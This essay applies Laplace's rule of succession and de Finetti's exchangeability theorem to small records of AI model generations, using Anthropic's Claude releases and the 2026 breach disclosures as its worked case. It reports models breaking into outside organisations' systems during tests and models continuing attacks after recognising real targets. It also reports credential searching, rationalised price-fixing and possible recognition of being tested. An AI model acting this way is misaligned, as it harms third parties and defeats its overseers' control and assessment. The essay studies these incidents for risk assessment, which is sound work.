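# Exchangeability and the rule of succession for small records of AI model generations

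## The question a record of past models is asked to answer

If a developer has released a dozen AI models over several years and none failed badly, one might conclude that the next probably won't either. This is an induction from a record, which mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century. The rule of succession is a formula that estimates the chance of failure on the next try from the number of past tries and failures. Exchangeability is a condition on the tries themselves, roughly that their order carries no information. An assessor needs this condition, or some substitute for it, to justify pooling old models to predict a new one. Both tools are hard to apply to AI models because there have been so few models and each differs from the last.

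People often reason from the record in public, usually without arithmetic. Gyges (2026), in the newsletter post *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, reassures readers partly on the ground that there was one big incident in July and there have been no big ones since. The Korea Times' editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) points out that newer models often beat their predecessors on safety benchmarks even as they grow more capable. *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, applies similar reasoning to the warnings themselves. It argues that companies were calling models too dangerous to publish before ChatGPT existed, so the latest such claim is probably more marketing than fact. Gyges also offers a cause (companies now watch their systems), and the editorial relies on a trend rather than a count. Developers make a more careful version of the argument when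 they say that a new model resembles its predecessors. All of them draw confidence about the next model from how earlier ones turned out, and arithmetic can at least put a number on that confidence.

The example used here is a record of 12 generations (n = 12), meaning 12 model releases that each count once, with no failures. Real records look worse. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists, among the disclosures of July to September 2026, OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and Google's admission that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Assuming no failures is therefore generous, which is useful because it gives the inference about as favorable a starting point as possible.

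### Three different answers

Most people want the record to give a best estimate of the chance that the next generation will fail. One estimate is the observed frequency, here 0 out of 12, or zero. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, explains that the observed frequency is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the data would have been most probable. But twelve clean generations don't show that a thirteenth cannot fail. Laplace's rule, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), avoids an estimate of zero. For an event that has happened every time so far, it puts the chance of a repeat at the number of past occurrences plus one, divided by that number plus two. Twelve clean generations give a 13/14 chance of another clean one and a 1/14 chance, about 7%, of a failure.

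A more cautious figure is the upper bound, the highest chance of failure at which twelve clean releases in a row would not be surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below one in twenty, the bound is about 22%, three times the 7% estimate from the same record. Both figures are correct, so a company that quotes the 7% and a critic who quotes the 22% needn't disagree. An insurer pricing a single release would use the estimate, while a regulator who has to defend a sign-off afterwards would look at the bound.

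A small chance of failure at each release adds up as developers keep releasing models. After twelve clean releases, an extension of Laplace's reasoning gives a chance of at least one failure of about 19% over the next three generations, 28% over the next five and 48% over the next twelve, so another twelve clean releases are only slightly more likely than not. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, finds the formula in Laplace and in the English logician Augustus De Morgan. A person could be comfortable with a 7% chance of failure at the next release and quite uncomfortable with a 48% chance over the next twelve.

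### The vocabulary

A trial is one run of an experiment that someone could, at least in principle, repeat, and that has two possible outcomes. Here the trial is a generation and the outcomes are "failed" and "clean". Treating two events as repetitions of the same thing takes judgement, and critics attacked the rule of succession on this point. The English logician William Stanley Jevons held that a person who sees one shark with a pilot fish beside it should put the odds at 2 to 1 that the next shark will have one too. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) reprints a reply by John Venn, another logician, who asked which features of the first sighting had to recur, such as the species of shark, the ocean or the season. The same problem arises with model releases, since a minor update and a model with ten times the training data may both go out under a new version number.

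The failure probability, p, is the chance that a given generation fails at least once over its whole deployment. It can be much larger than the chance of failure per use. If a model fails on average once in a million uses, and people use it a million times, its failure probability is about 63%.

Trials are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the others. Laplace's rule is to multiply the probabilities of independent events to get the chance that they all happen. If every model generation has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that a developer still releases twelve in a row without a failure is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

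Serafino points out, though, that if we know only that the trials are independent, past results don't help us predict the next one, because the chance of success on that trial is the same whatever happened before. We can learn from past results when the trials also share a single unknown p, because each result is then evidence about p. Statisticians call trials that share one fixed probability and do not influence one another independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

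The prior is the probability distribution an assessor assigns to the possible values of p before looking at the record. The posterior is that distribution revised in light of the record. Laplace illustrates the procedure with an urn that holds two balls, each black or white. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn therefore holds either one ball of each colour or two white ones. Laplace's prior treats these two cases as equally probable. A mixed urn would yield two whites a quarter of the time and an all-white urn would always do so, so the posterior is 1/5 for the mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white one. The chance of a third white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

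That result depends partly on the prior. If a coin toss had settled the colour of each ball, mixed urns would be twice as common as all-white ones. The posterior would then be 1/3 for a mixed urn and 2/3 for an all-white one, and the chance of a third white would drop to 5/6. Two draws are too few to outweigh the prior, and twelve generations is also a small number.

Bounds on p can be confidence bounds or credible bounds, and even careful writers confuse the two. For a frequentist, Serafino writes, probability is long-run frequency and p is a fixed but unknown number. Since p is either below 22% or not, it makes no sense to speak of a 95% chance that it is. A 95% confidence bound instead guarantees that an assessor who applied the same method to many records would get a bound at or above the true p at least 95% of the time. For a Bayesian, p has a probability distribution, and a 95% credible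 bound means that, given the prior and the record, there is a 95% chance that p lies below it. Most readers expect a bound to mean this, but the assessor has to defend the prior. After 12 clean generations, the confidence bound is about 22%, and the credible bound is about 21% for an assessor who started out treating all values of p alike. The two are close because of that prior. An assessor who started out thinking failure likely would get a higher credible bound from the same record.

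### The sunrise problem

Much of this machinery was developed around the question of how sure anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. David Hume wrote in 1739 that a person who called the sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price, a British moral philosopher, took up the example in his appendix to a posthumous essay by his friend Thomas Bayes, which he sent to the Royal Society in 1763. Price imagines someone newly arrived in the world who watches the sun come back. One return gives odds of 3 to 1 that a further return is more likely than not, and the odds rise with every sunrise, but no finite number of sunrises gives certainty. He warns that the calculation supposes "a previous total ignorance of nature". Price had looked for a range of values for the unknown chance, but Laplace wanted a single figure for the next morning. He took recorded history as five thousand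 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell thinks Laplace may have received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote, and that most of it ignores his next sentence, which says the number is "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what governs days and seasons. Someone who knows the cause of sunrises should therefore not rely on the count alone.

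Price's appendix also contains an example similar to the dozen clean trials. An event has happened ten times without failing, and Price finds that the chance its probability lies between 2/3 and 16/17 is very nearly one half. Ten clean trials therefore leave about an even chance that the failure probability is between 6% and 33%, which is a wide range. Price also made forecasts in a 1767 book. As Stigler recounts, he supposed that a million high tides had all come in on schedule, put the odds at 1,600,000 to one that the next would too, and remarked that one should expect at least one failure over a further 1,600,000 tides.

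Laplace's caveat is reassuring about the sun, because an astronomer has better reasons than a tally of mornings to expect it to rise. De Morgan generalised the caveat, calling the probabilities that the rule yields "merely minima", which other sources of knowledge might raise. This doesn't carry over to AI models, because knowing how developers build them may well lower one's confidence in the next release.

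### Why AI generations are a hard case

Laplace had nearly two million sunrises, all alike as far as anyone could see. In a record of only a dozen model generations, each entry noticeably changes the estimate. If all twelve were clean, the estimated chance that the next one fails is 7.1%. A thirteenth clean generation would lower it to 6.7%, and a failure would raise it to 13.3%. An assessor who misfiles one incident can change the estimate about as much as a failure would.

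Unlike successive sunrises, successive models also differ because developers change them on purpose. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and more than ten times the training data. Laplace considered the extreme case, a game of heads and tails in which the players change the coin at each throw, and thought it absurd to take any account of past throws in that game. The change between model generations is presumably less extreme, since a developer carries over staff, methods and much of the training recipe, but an assessor has to argue for how much less.

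The changes may also have a direction. Serafino gives the example of a footballer who is improving at penalties, so three misses followed by two goals is more probable than two goals followed by three misses. If The Korea Times is right about safety benchmarks, a developer may be improving in the same way, and an old failure should count for less than a recent one.

But growing capability makes a clean record less reassuring. A model that can't write a working exploit won't break into anyone's servers, however badly its training went, so some of the clean entries early in a record may be evidence only that the models were weak. According to Millar, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that AI is already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage and merely lacks the capability. (A misaligned system pursues ends its makers did not intend.) If so, a thirteenth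 generation could fail after twelve clean ones, for a reason the earlier models were too weak to reveal.

The Korea Times reports that follow-up analyses traced the recent incidents more to flaws in oversight and engineering than to mysterious new abilities, and that standard security practice can deal with those flaws. This is a fair point about the remedy, but it gives less support to predictions from the record of past models. A weaker model in the same poorly guarded test environment might have caused no incident, and its generation would have been recorded as having none.

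## Building the record: what counts as a generation and as a failure

An assessor has to list the generations before applying any formula, and choices made in compiling the list can change the answer more than the choice of formula. For example, the record of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has as few as 3 entries or as many as 38, depending on what counts as a generation. It also has either no failures or many, depending on what counts as a failure.

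### What counts as a generation

The simplest unit is the named release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page of withdrawal notices for customers, covers Claude models back to version 1.0. A record that starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 leaves out nine earlier releases. Nobody has linked those nine to a failure, so including them would make the record look better but add little information about recent models.

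The date in an older Claude model's technical name is not its launch date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) announced that model on 24 November, but its name carries the date 1 November. Anthropic promises not to withdraw newer models before a certain day, which for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 5 is exactly a year after launch. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) dates that model's launch to 30 June. The latest entries are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026. The launch date of Mythos Preview comes from another source. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, puts it in April 2026, for a restricted group of organisations.

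In the table below, dates up to September 2025 come from the models' names. Most later dates come from the withdrawal promises, assuming the one-year pattern holds throughout.

| Date | Named releases | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Opus 3, Sonnet 3 | 2 |
| 7 March 2024 | Haiku 3 | 3 |
| 20 June 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | 4 |
| 22 October 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 (second version), Haiku 3.5 | 6 |
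| 19 February 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 7 |
| 14 May 2025 | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 9 |
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 10 |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 11 |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 12 |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 13 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 14 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 15 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 17 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 18 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | 20 |
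| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 22 |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | 24 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 25 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 26 |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 27 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 29 |

Twenty-nine overstates the number of different models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying the same of Fable and Mythos in general. Counting each of the three Fable and Mythos pairs as one model leaves 26.

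One could instead count version numbers, so that Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and anything else numbered 4 make one generation. This gives 13 generations, or 14 with Mythos Preview, which has no number. But companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and they don't always stick to them. In announcing Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions a "Sonnet 3.6", but its deprecations page doesn't list that name and has two models called Sonnet 3.5. Counting only whole numbers (Claude 3, 4 and 5) avoids such problems but leaves only three generations.

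The pretrained base model, produced by the long first stage of training on text, is probably the unit with the best scientific case. Developers can build several releases from one base by training it further, and flaws in the base may show up in all of them, so these releases are dependent trials. Developers seldom disclose which releases share a base. Anthropic's deprecations page lists names and dates but not the base each model was built from, so the number of bases behind the 26 models could be anywhere from a handful to 26.

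An assessor should choose what counts as a generation to suit the question. Someone deciding whether to approve the next release, which could well be a small update, needs a record that includes small updates. Someone worried about the next big jump in capability should count only the big jumps and accept a tiny n. The assessor should make this choice before looking at the failures, because otherwise they could pick whichever n gives the most convenient answer.

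A company may run a powerful unreleased model internally for months, and a list of its products will omit it. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes a November 2026 report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report identified three such models at Anthropic. The company finished training them between July and October, and its staff were already using them for research. If the worry is about what a model might do inside the company that built it, the record should include these models as well as released ones.

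Pooling all developers would give a much larger n, but it would mix companies with different methods and disclosure habits. According to *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public. A developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them will have a worse record than an equally unsafe developer that does neither. Picking one developer because its record is clean can also mislead. If ten developers each had a 20% failure probability per generation, there would be about an even chance that at least one had released twelve generations in a row without a failure.

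### What counts as a failure

The narrowest definition of failure is a catastrophe, such as an event that kills hundreds of people. By that definition, none of the 29 Claude releases has failed, and almost any other record would also show no failures. People care most about catastrophes, but the record provides little information about them, because a model may come close to causing one many times without counting as a failure.

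At the other extreme, an assessor could count any misaligned act in a test. Developers report many such acts in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. In its September assessment of the year's incidents, Anthropic (2026) recalls that Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation and that Mythos Preview searched for user credentials without permission. It also found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in simulated versions of the incidents. Including the models involved in the incidents themselves, at least seven releases since February 2026 have failed, and the number would surely grow if someone ran today's tests on older models. Under this definition, it is clear without a formula that the next model's chance of failing is close to one. The count also depends heavily on how much testing the developer does.

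Unauthorised action against a real outside organisation, called a breach here, falls between these. A breach does real harm to somebody who never agreed to take part, and breaches are rare enough that an assessor can learn something from counting them.

The first disclosure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, with the earliest incident in April. This happened during tests of hacking ability in environments that an outside partner had built. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

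On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth breach, in which an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (a version saved partway through training) had broken into third-party systems in January 2026. The count had not changed by late October. Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report, finds the same four models in the documents the company filed for its planned stock market listing. The count may still rise, because Anthropic announced in September that METR would independently investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

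Three releases therefore have a known breach: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The share of failures depends on the unit.

| Unit | n | Generations with a known breach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named releases since Claude 1.0 | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Named releases since Claude 3 Opus | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Distinct models, with Fable and Mythos merged | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Version numbers, plus Mythos Preview | 14 | 3 | 21% |
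| Whole-number generations | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The real record also matched the running example at one point. The first twelve named releases, from Claude 3 Opus to Haiku 4.5, have no known breach, so in October 2025 an assessor could have recorded n = 12 with no failures and estimated a 7% chance of failure for the next release. That release, Opus 4.5, was clean, but the one after it, Opus 4.6, counted as a failure. This doesn't refute the 7% estimate, and the same reasoning gave about a 19% chance of at least one failure in three releases, but it does show that twelve clean entries provide little assurance.

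Several of these marks are open to dispute. Striking the failure of the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint, which would leave two failures, seems too lenient. Customers never used that checkpoint, but it came out of the same effort as the released model, and an assessor wants to know what such an effort can produce.

A more serious objection is that all four breaches took place in tests that Anthropic runs before release. If deployment means public use, no Claude release has a known breach. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for treating public use separately. It switches off some safeguards in these tests to see what a model can do, and it found that the filters shipped with Fable 5 would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July. Someone assessing the product that customers buy might accept this. But the breaches affected real organisations, regardless of whether the model was on sale.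 A regulator who wants to know whether the next model will harm outsiders has to count deployment from when the developer first runs the model in a setting from which it could reach them.

Unsuccessful attempts are another hard case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. The model acted against a real outside software project and, Kumari reports, did not succeed. This counts as a failure if the definition covers any unauthorised action, but not if it requires actual access. Mythos 5 already had a failure on record, so the definition doesn't change how it is classified here, but it would for a model whose only lapse was an unsuccessful attempt.

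Every row in the table excludes the internal research model because it was not released. An assessor who includes it adds a failure, but should in fairness also include the other unreleased models, most of which have no known breach. Adding METR's three to the 26 distinct models would then give four failures in 29 or 30 entries (14% or 13%), depending on whether the internal research model is one of the three. That is close to the figure without the unreleased models.

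### A failure belongs to a model in a setting

Whether a model is recorded as having failed can depend on its test environment as well as its dispositions. Anthropic believes that none of the 2026 breaches would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. If so, the same models, with the same dispositions, would have been recorded as clean.

The setting doesn't explain everything, though, because models behave differently in the same setting. When Anthropic replayed the July incident with the outside software project from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs. Kumari writes that three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The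 models in that exercise always correctly stated that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

Chance also affects the recorded outcome. The internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. This looked reassuring in July, but when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A record that noted only "stopped" or "continued" would have treated the outcome of one draw as the model's usual behavior.

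Whether a generation counts as a failure also depends on how many times the developer runs it. The July review covered 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six of them, about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a generation with 1,000 runs will probably stay clean, while one with 100,000 probably won't. A small model with little testing can therefore count as clean while a safer model with a lot of testing counts as a failure.

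Earlier Claude models may never have faced anything comparable. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Sonnet 3.7, using 40 challenges. The six releases before that could not have failed such a test because the company wasn't running any. The tests also varied among later models. In September Anthropic acknowledged that it had never run an exercise of this kind that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

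The newest entries have the opposite problem, since Anthropic has tightened security around its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and a requirement that outside testers check a sandbox's isolation before each evaluation. Seven named releases have come out since the July disclosure. If they remain free of failures, that will be partly due to the new safeguards.

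This leaves 16 releases, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 5, that came after the first cybersecurity evaluations and before the new precautions. All three failures are among them, a failure rate of 19%, almost twice the 10% for the full list. Even 16 is probably too large a denominator. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 much less able at cybersecurity tasks than its Opus models of the time, so its lack of failures may partly reflect weaker ability. An assessor who wants a single denominator should count only the generations that had a real opportunity to fail, and describe that opportunity next to the number.

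### How late a failure comes to light

A breach is easier to miss than a catastrophe, and in these cases nearly everyone who might have noticed did not. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open connection. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but acknowledges that it mostly ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

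OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. Anthropic began on 23 July and found the three breaches the next day, when the earliest was about three months old. The January breach took longer to find because the July search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further case of similar severity.

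Meanwhile, people were already drawing on the record. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from early 2026, gives "Experience with prior models" as the first support for its prior expectations about the new one. When the company wrote it, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems, and nobody knew. METR (2026) reviewed the report and had noticed minor misaligned behaviours that the company's assessment missed. It suspected that others remained undetected, and worried that models might recognise when they were being tested, which would make the assessment less sensitive. The January breach was more serious than these minor behaviours and different in kind, but METR was right to suspect that the assessment had gaps.

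The estimate from Laplace's rule rises when past breaches are discovered late. On 29 July 2026 the record held 22 named releases with no known breach, and the rule gave a 1/24 chance that the next would fail, about 4%. A day later, two of the 22 were known to have failed, and the estimate was 3/24, or 12.5%. On 9 September the record held 24 releases and three known failures, which gives 4/26, about 15%. The estimate more than tripled in six weeks because people looked for breaches, all of which had happened by 29 July.

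Anthropic's classification of the events changed as well. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, it judged that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and called both forms of misalignment. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own stated reasoning. An assessor who counted only alignment failures would have recorded none on 30 July and at least one on 9 September, from the same incidents.

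There are two ways to allow for late detection. The first is to leave out entries that are too recent to judge. The January breach took about seven months to surface, so in mid-November 2026 a cautious assessor might leave out all releases since the end of April. That removes 12 entries and leaves 17, with two failures, or 12%. The 12 include Mythos 5, whose failure is already known. Keeping it would give three failures in 18, or 17%, which is too high because recent releases would then be counted only if they had failed.

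An assessor can instead estimate d, the chance that a failure has become known by now. If generations fail with probability p, a share pd of them will be marked as failures, so dividing the observed share by d gives an estimate of p. With three marked failures in 29 and d = 0.5, the corrected figure is about 21% instead of 10%. Nobody knows d for AI developers, and it has presumably risen since July, but an assessor who uses the raw share is in effect assuming that d is 1.

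The correction for undetected failures matters even when the record contains no failures. Suppose the true failure probability is 20%. With perfect detection, the probability of twelve clean generations in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%. If half of all failures go undetected, each generation has a 10% chance of being marked as failed, and the probability of twelve clean marks rises to 0.9^12, or about 28%. The clean record is then much weaker evidence against a failure probability of 20%.

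### Records that only survivors can read

If a model had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the failure, so a clean record may prove less than it seems to. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the general form of this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and similar dangers. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about observers, not to the company.) Observers can only find themselves on a planet whose history allowed them to exist, so the paper concludes that the historical record will understate the rate of the worst events. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could observe such a catastrophe in their own past but denies that this biases the estimate. The question is whether the observer's own survival counts as evidence. Suppose the chance of extinction per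 generation is either 1% or 20%, both seem equally likely beforehand, and twelve generations have passed. If one takes survival for granted, a clean record was certain either way, and the odds stay even. But survival had a probability of about 89% in the safer case and 7% in the more dangerous one, and someone who takes that into account ends up 93% confident in the safer case, just as an outside observer would. Thomas seems right, roughly because the assessor did learn something by surviving. In any case, the dispute concerns only failures that would kill everyone keeping the record. The breaches of 2026 were not failures of this kind, and they were miscounted for months because nobody had checked.

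## Exchangeability: the condition for pooling generations

The summary "three failures in 29 releases" omits which releases failed. This does no harm if the order of the outcomes is uninformative. Trials with this property are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of a sequence of outcomes has the same probability as the original.

If we write 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean release, three generations have eight possible sequences. Three of these contain one failure (100, 010 and 001), and if the generations are exchangeable, these three are equally probable. The sequences with two failures (110, 101 and 011) must also be equally probable, but their probability can differ from that of the one-failure sequences. An assessor could, for example, give 60% to 000, 10% to each sequence with one failure, 3% to each with two, and 1% to 111.

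Another assessor believes that the developer is improving, and gives the three generations independent failure probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. The sequence 100 then has a probability of 21.6%, 010 has 12.6% and 001 has 5.6%. The generations are not exchangeable for this assessor, and "one failure in three" is a poor summary, because a failure in the newest model would be much more surprising than one in the oldest.

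Exchangeability greatly reduces how many probabilities a person needs to state their beliefs about a run of yes/no trials. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, counts them for 12 trials. There are 4,096 possible sequences, so one has to choose 4,095 probabilities (the last follows because they add up to 1). If the trials are exchangeable, 12 are enough, because one only needs the chance of each possible total of failures, and these chances also add up to 1.

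### Exchangeable trials need not be independent

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) trials are always exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence is then a product, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But exchangeable trials aren't always i.i.d. Suppose an urn holds 12 balls, 3 of them red, and someone draws all 12 without replacement. The 3 reds can fall among the 12 draws in 220 equally probable ways, so the draws are exchangeable. Each draw has a 1/4 chance of being red, but the draws aren't independent. If the first ball is red, only 2 of the remaining 11 are red, so the chance of red on the second draw falls from 25% to about 18%.

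A draw can also make the same result more likely on the next draw. In a Pólya urn, one returns each drawn ball and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one black ball, the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3 after a red and 1/3 after a black. These draws are exchangeable too. For example, each of the three sequences with one red in three draws has a probability of 1/12.

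Model generations seem more like the Pólya urn. A failure is evidence about the developer's methods, so it raises the probability we assign to later failures, and a clean release lowers it. Poirier notes that people can learn from experience because of the dependence between exchangeable trials.

### De Finetti's theorem

Around 1930 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability, in sequences that can go on for ever, amounts to having one unknown failure probability. Suppose that every finite stretch of an endless sequence of yes/no trials is exchangeable. Then there is a unique probability distribution μ, over the numbers from 0 to 1, such that for every n

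P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(p)

The left side is the probability of one particular sequence of n outcomes, of which s are failures. The expression pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of that sequence if every generation failed independently with the same probability p, with a factor p for each failure and 1 − p for each clean release. The integral averages this over all possible values of p, weighted by μ. This is equivalent to drawing a single unknown p from the distribution μ and then running i.i.d. trials with it.

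In Bayesian terms, μ is the prior. Poirier stresses that its existence follows from the theorem and is not assumed. Someone who judges an endless sequence exchangeable has a prior over p, even if they have never thought about p. If μ puts all its weight on one value, the trials are i.i.d., and if it spreads its weight evenly, the formula leads to Laplace's rule.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that an assessor's prior has only two possible values. The assessor thinks a developer's methods are equally likely to be good, with a 5% chance of failure per generation, or poor, with a 30% chance. The probability of any three-generation sequence with one failure is ½ × 0.05 × 0.95² + ½ × 0.30 × 0.70², or about 9.6%, wherever the failure falls. Before seeing any results, the assessor puts the chance that a given generation fails at 17.5%. Twelve clean generations would be much more probable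 with good methods (54%) than with poor ones (1.4%), so after seeing them the assessor is 97.5% confident that the methods are good. The chance that the thirteenth generation fails drops to 5.6%.

*The de Finetti Representation Theorem*, a set of McGill University lecture notes, explains where the unknown p comes from. Its proof treats the n generations of interest as the start of a much longer run of N. Given the number of failures among the N, exchangeability makes every arrangement of those failures equally probable. The first n outcomes are then like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, with one red ball for each failure.

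When N is very large, removing a few balls hardly changes the urn, so drawing without replacement is nearly the same as drawing with replacement. Drawing with replacement is an i.i.d. process in which p is the share of red balls. If a quarter of the balls are red, the chance that the first three draws are all clean is 38.2% with 12 balls in the urn, 41.8% with 120, and 42.2% (0.75³) in the limit. We don't know the share of red balls, so we have a probability distribution over it, and μ is the limit of that distribution as N grows.

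The theorem justifies counting failures and ignoring their order, because only s and n appear on the right-hand side of the formula. It also justifies using past trials to predict the next one, because all the trials share the same unknown p. It doesn't fix how strong that evidence is, which depends on μ. Zabell explains that after a sufficiently long run, almost any prior leads to a forecast close to the observed frequency, but twelve generations are too few for that. An assessor who thought the failure rate was either 5% or 30% can't arrive at a forecast below 5%, even if the record contains no failures.

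### A dozen generations are not an endless sequence

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a short one. Suppose one of two models has a flawed component that is certain to make it fail, but nobody knows which. Then P(10) = P(01) = 1/2, while 00 and 11 are impossible. This is exchangeable, but no distribution over p can reproduce it. Because 11 never happens, the average of p² would have to be zero, so p would always be 0. Because 00 never happens, the average of (1 − p)² would also have to be zero, so p would always be 1.

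The pair can't be extended to a third model and remain exchangeable. Exchangeability would require every two of the three outcomes to differ, as the original pair did, but two of any three yes/no outcomes must match. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan use the same pair as an example of a sequence that can't be extended in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, call an exchangeable sequence extendible if it could be the beginning of a longer exchangeable one. A sequence that comes from a shared unknown p is always extendible, to any length. The sequence produced by emptying an urn of different items can't be extended by even one draw.

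Correlation is a rough guide to whether a sequence can be treated as trials with a shared unknown p. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, show that such trials never have a negative correlation, because whatever we learn about p from one trial applies equally to the others. Negative correlation also limits how long an exchangeable sequence can be. If each pair of trials has a correlation of −0.01, the sequence can't be much longer than 100 trials.

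*Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability* (Wood, 1992) calculates the probability that a randomly chosen exchangeable sequence could be the start of an infinite one. The probability is two in three for two yes/no trials, 30% for three, and less than one in a billion for twelve. These low figures are not a strong objection to using the theorem on small records, because nobody picks their beliefs at random. A sequence can't be extended when the total number of failures is constrained in advance, as in the urn with three red balls. AI releases don't have a fixed stock of failures to use up, so most assessors would be willing to imagine the sequence going on.

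#### How large the error can be

The theorem also holds approximately for a short sequence that is part of a long enough exchangeable one. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, showed that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length to which one can extend the sequence. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, bounded the difference between the first n trials of an exchangeable sequence of length N and the closest mixture of i.i.d. trials. The probability of any single event differs between the two by at most 2n/N for yes/no outcomes, and by at most n(n − 1)/(2N) for outcomes of any kind. Both bounds hold for yes/no outcomes, so the smaller one applies. The paper gives these bounds as 4n/N and n(n − 1)/N because it defines distance as twice the largest difference in the probability of an event.

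The second of these follows from comparing draws with and without replacement, a connection that Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) review in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. The two kinds of draw differ only if drawing with replacement picks the same ball twice. Among n draws from N balls there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/N chance of being the same ball, so the chance of any repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For the pair of models with one flawed component, n and N are both 2, so the bound is one half. The true error is also one half, because two i.i.d. trials give different outcomes with probability at most one half, while this pair always gives different outcomes.

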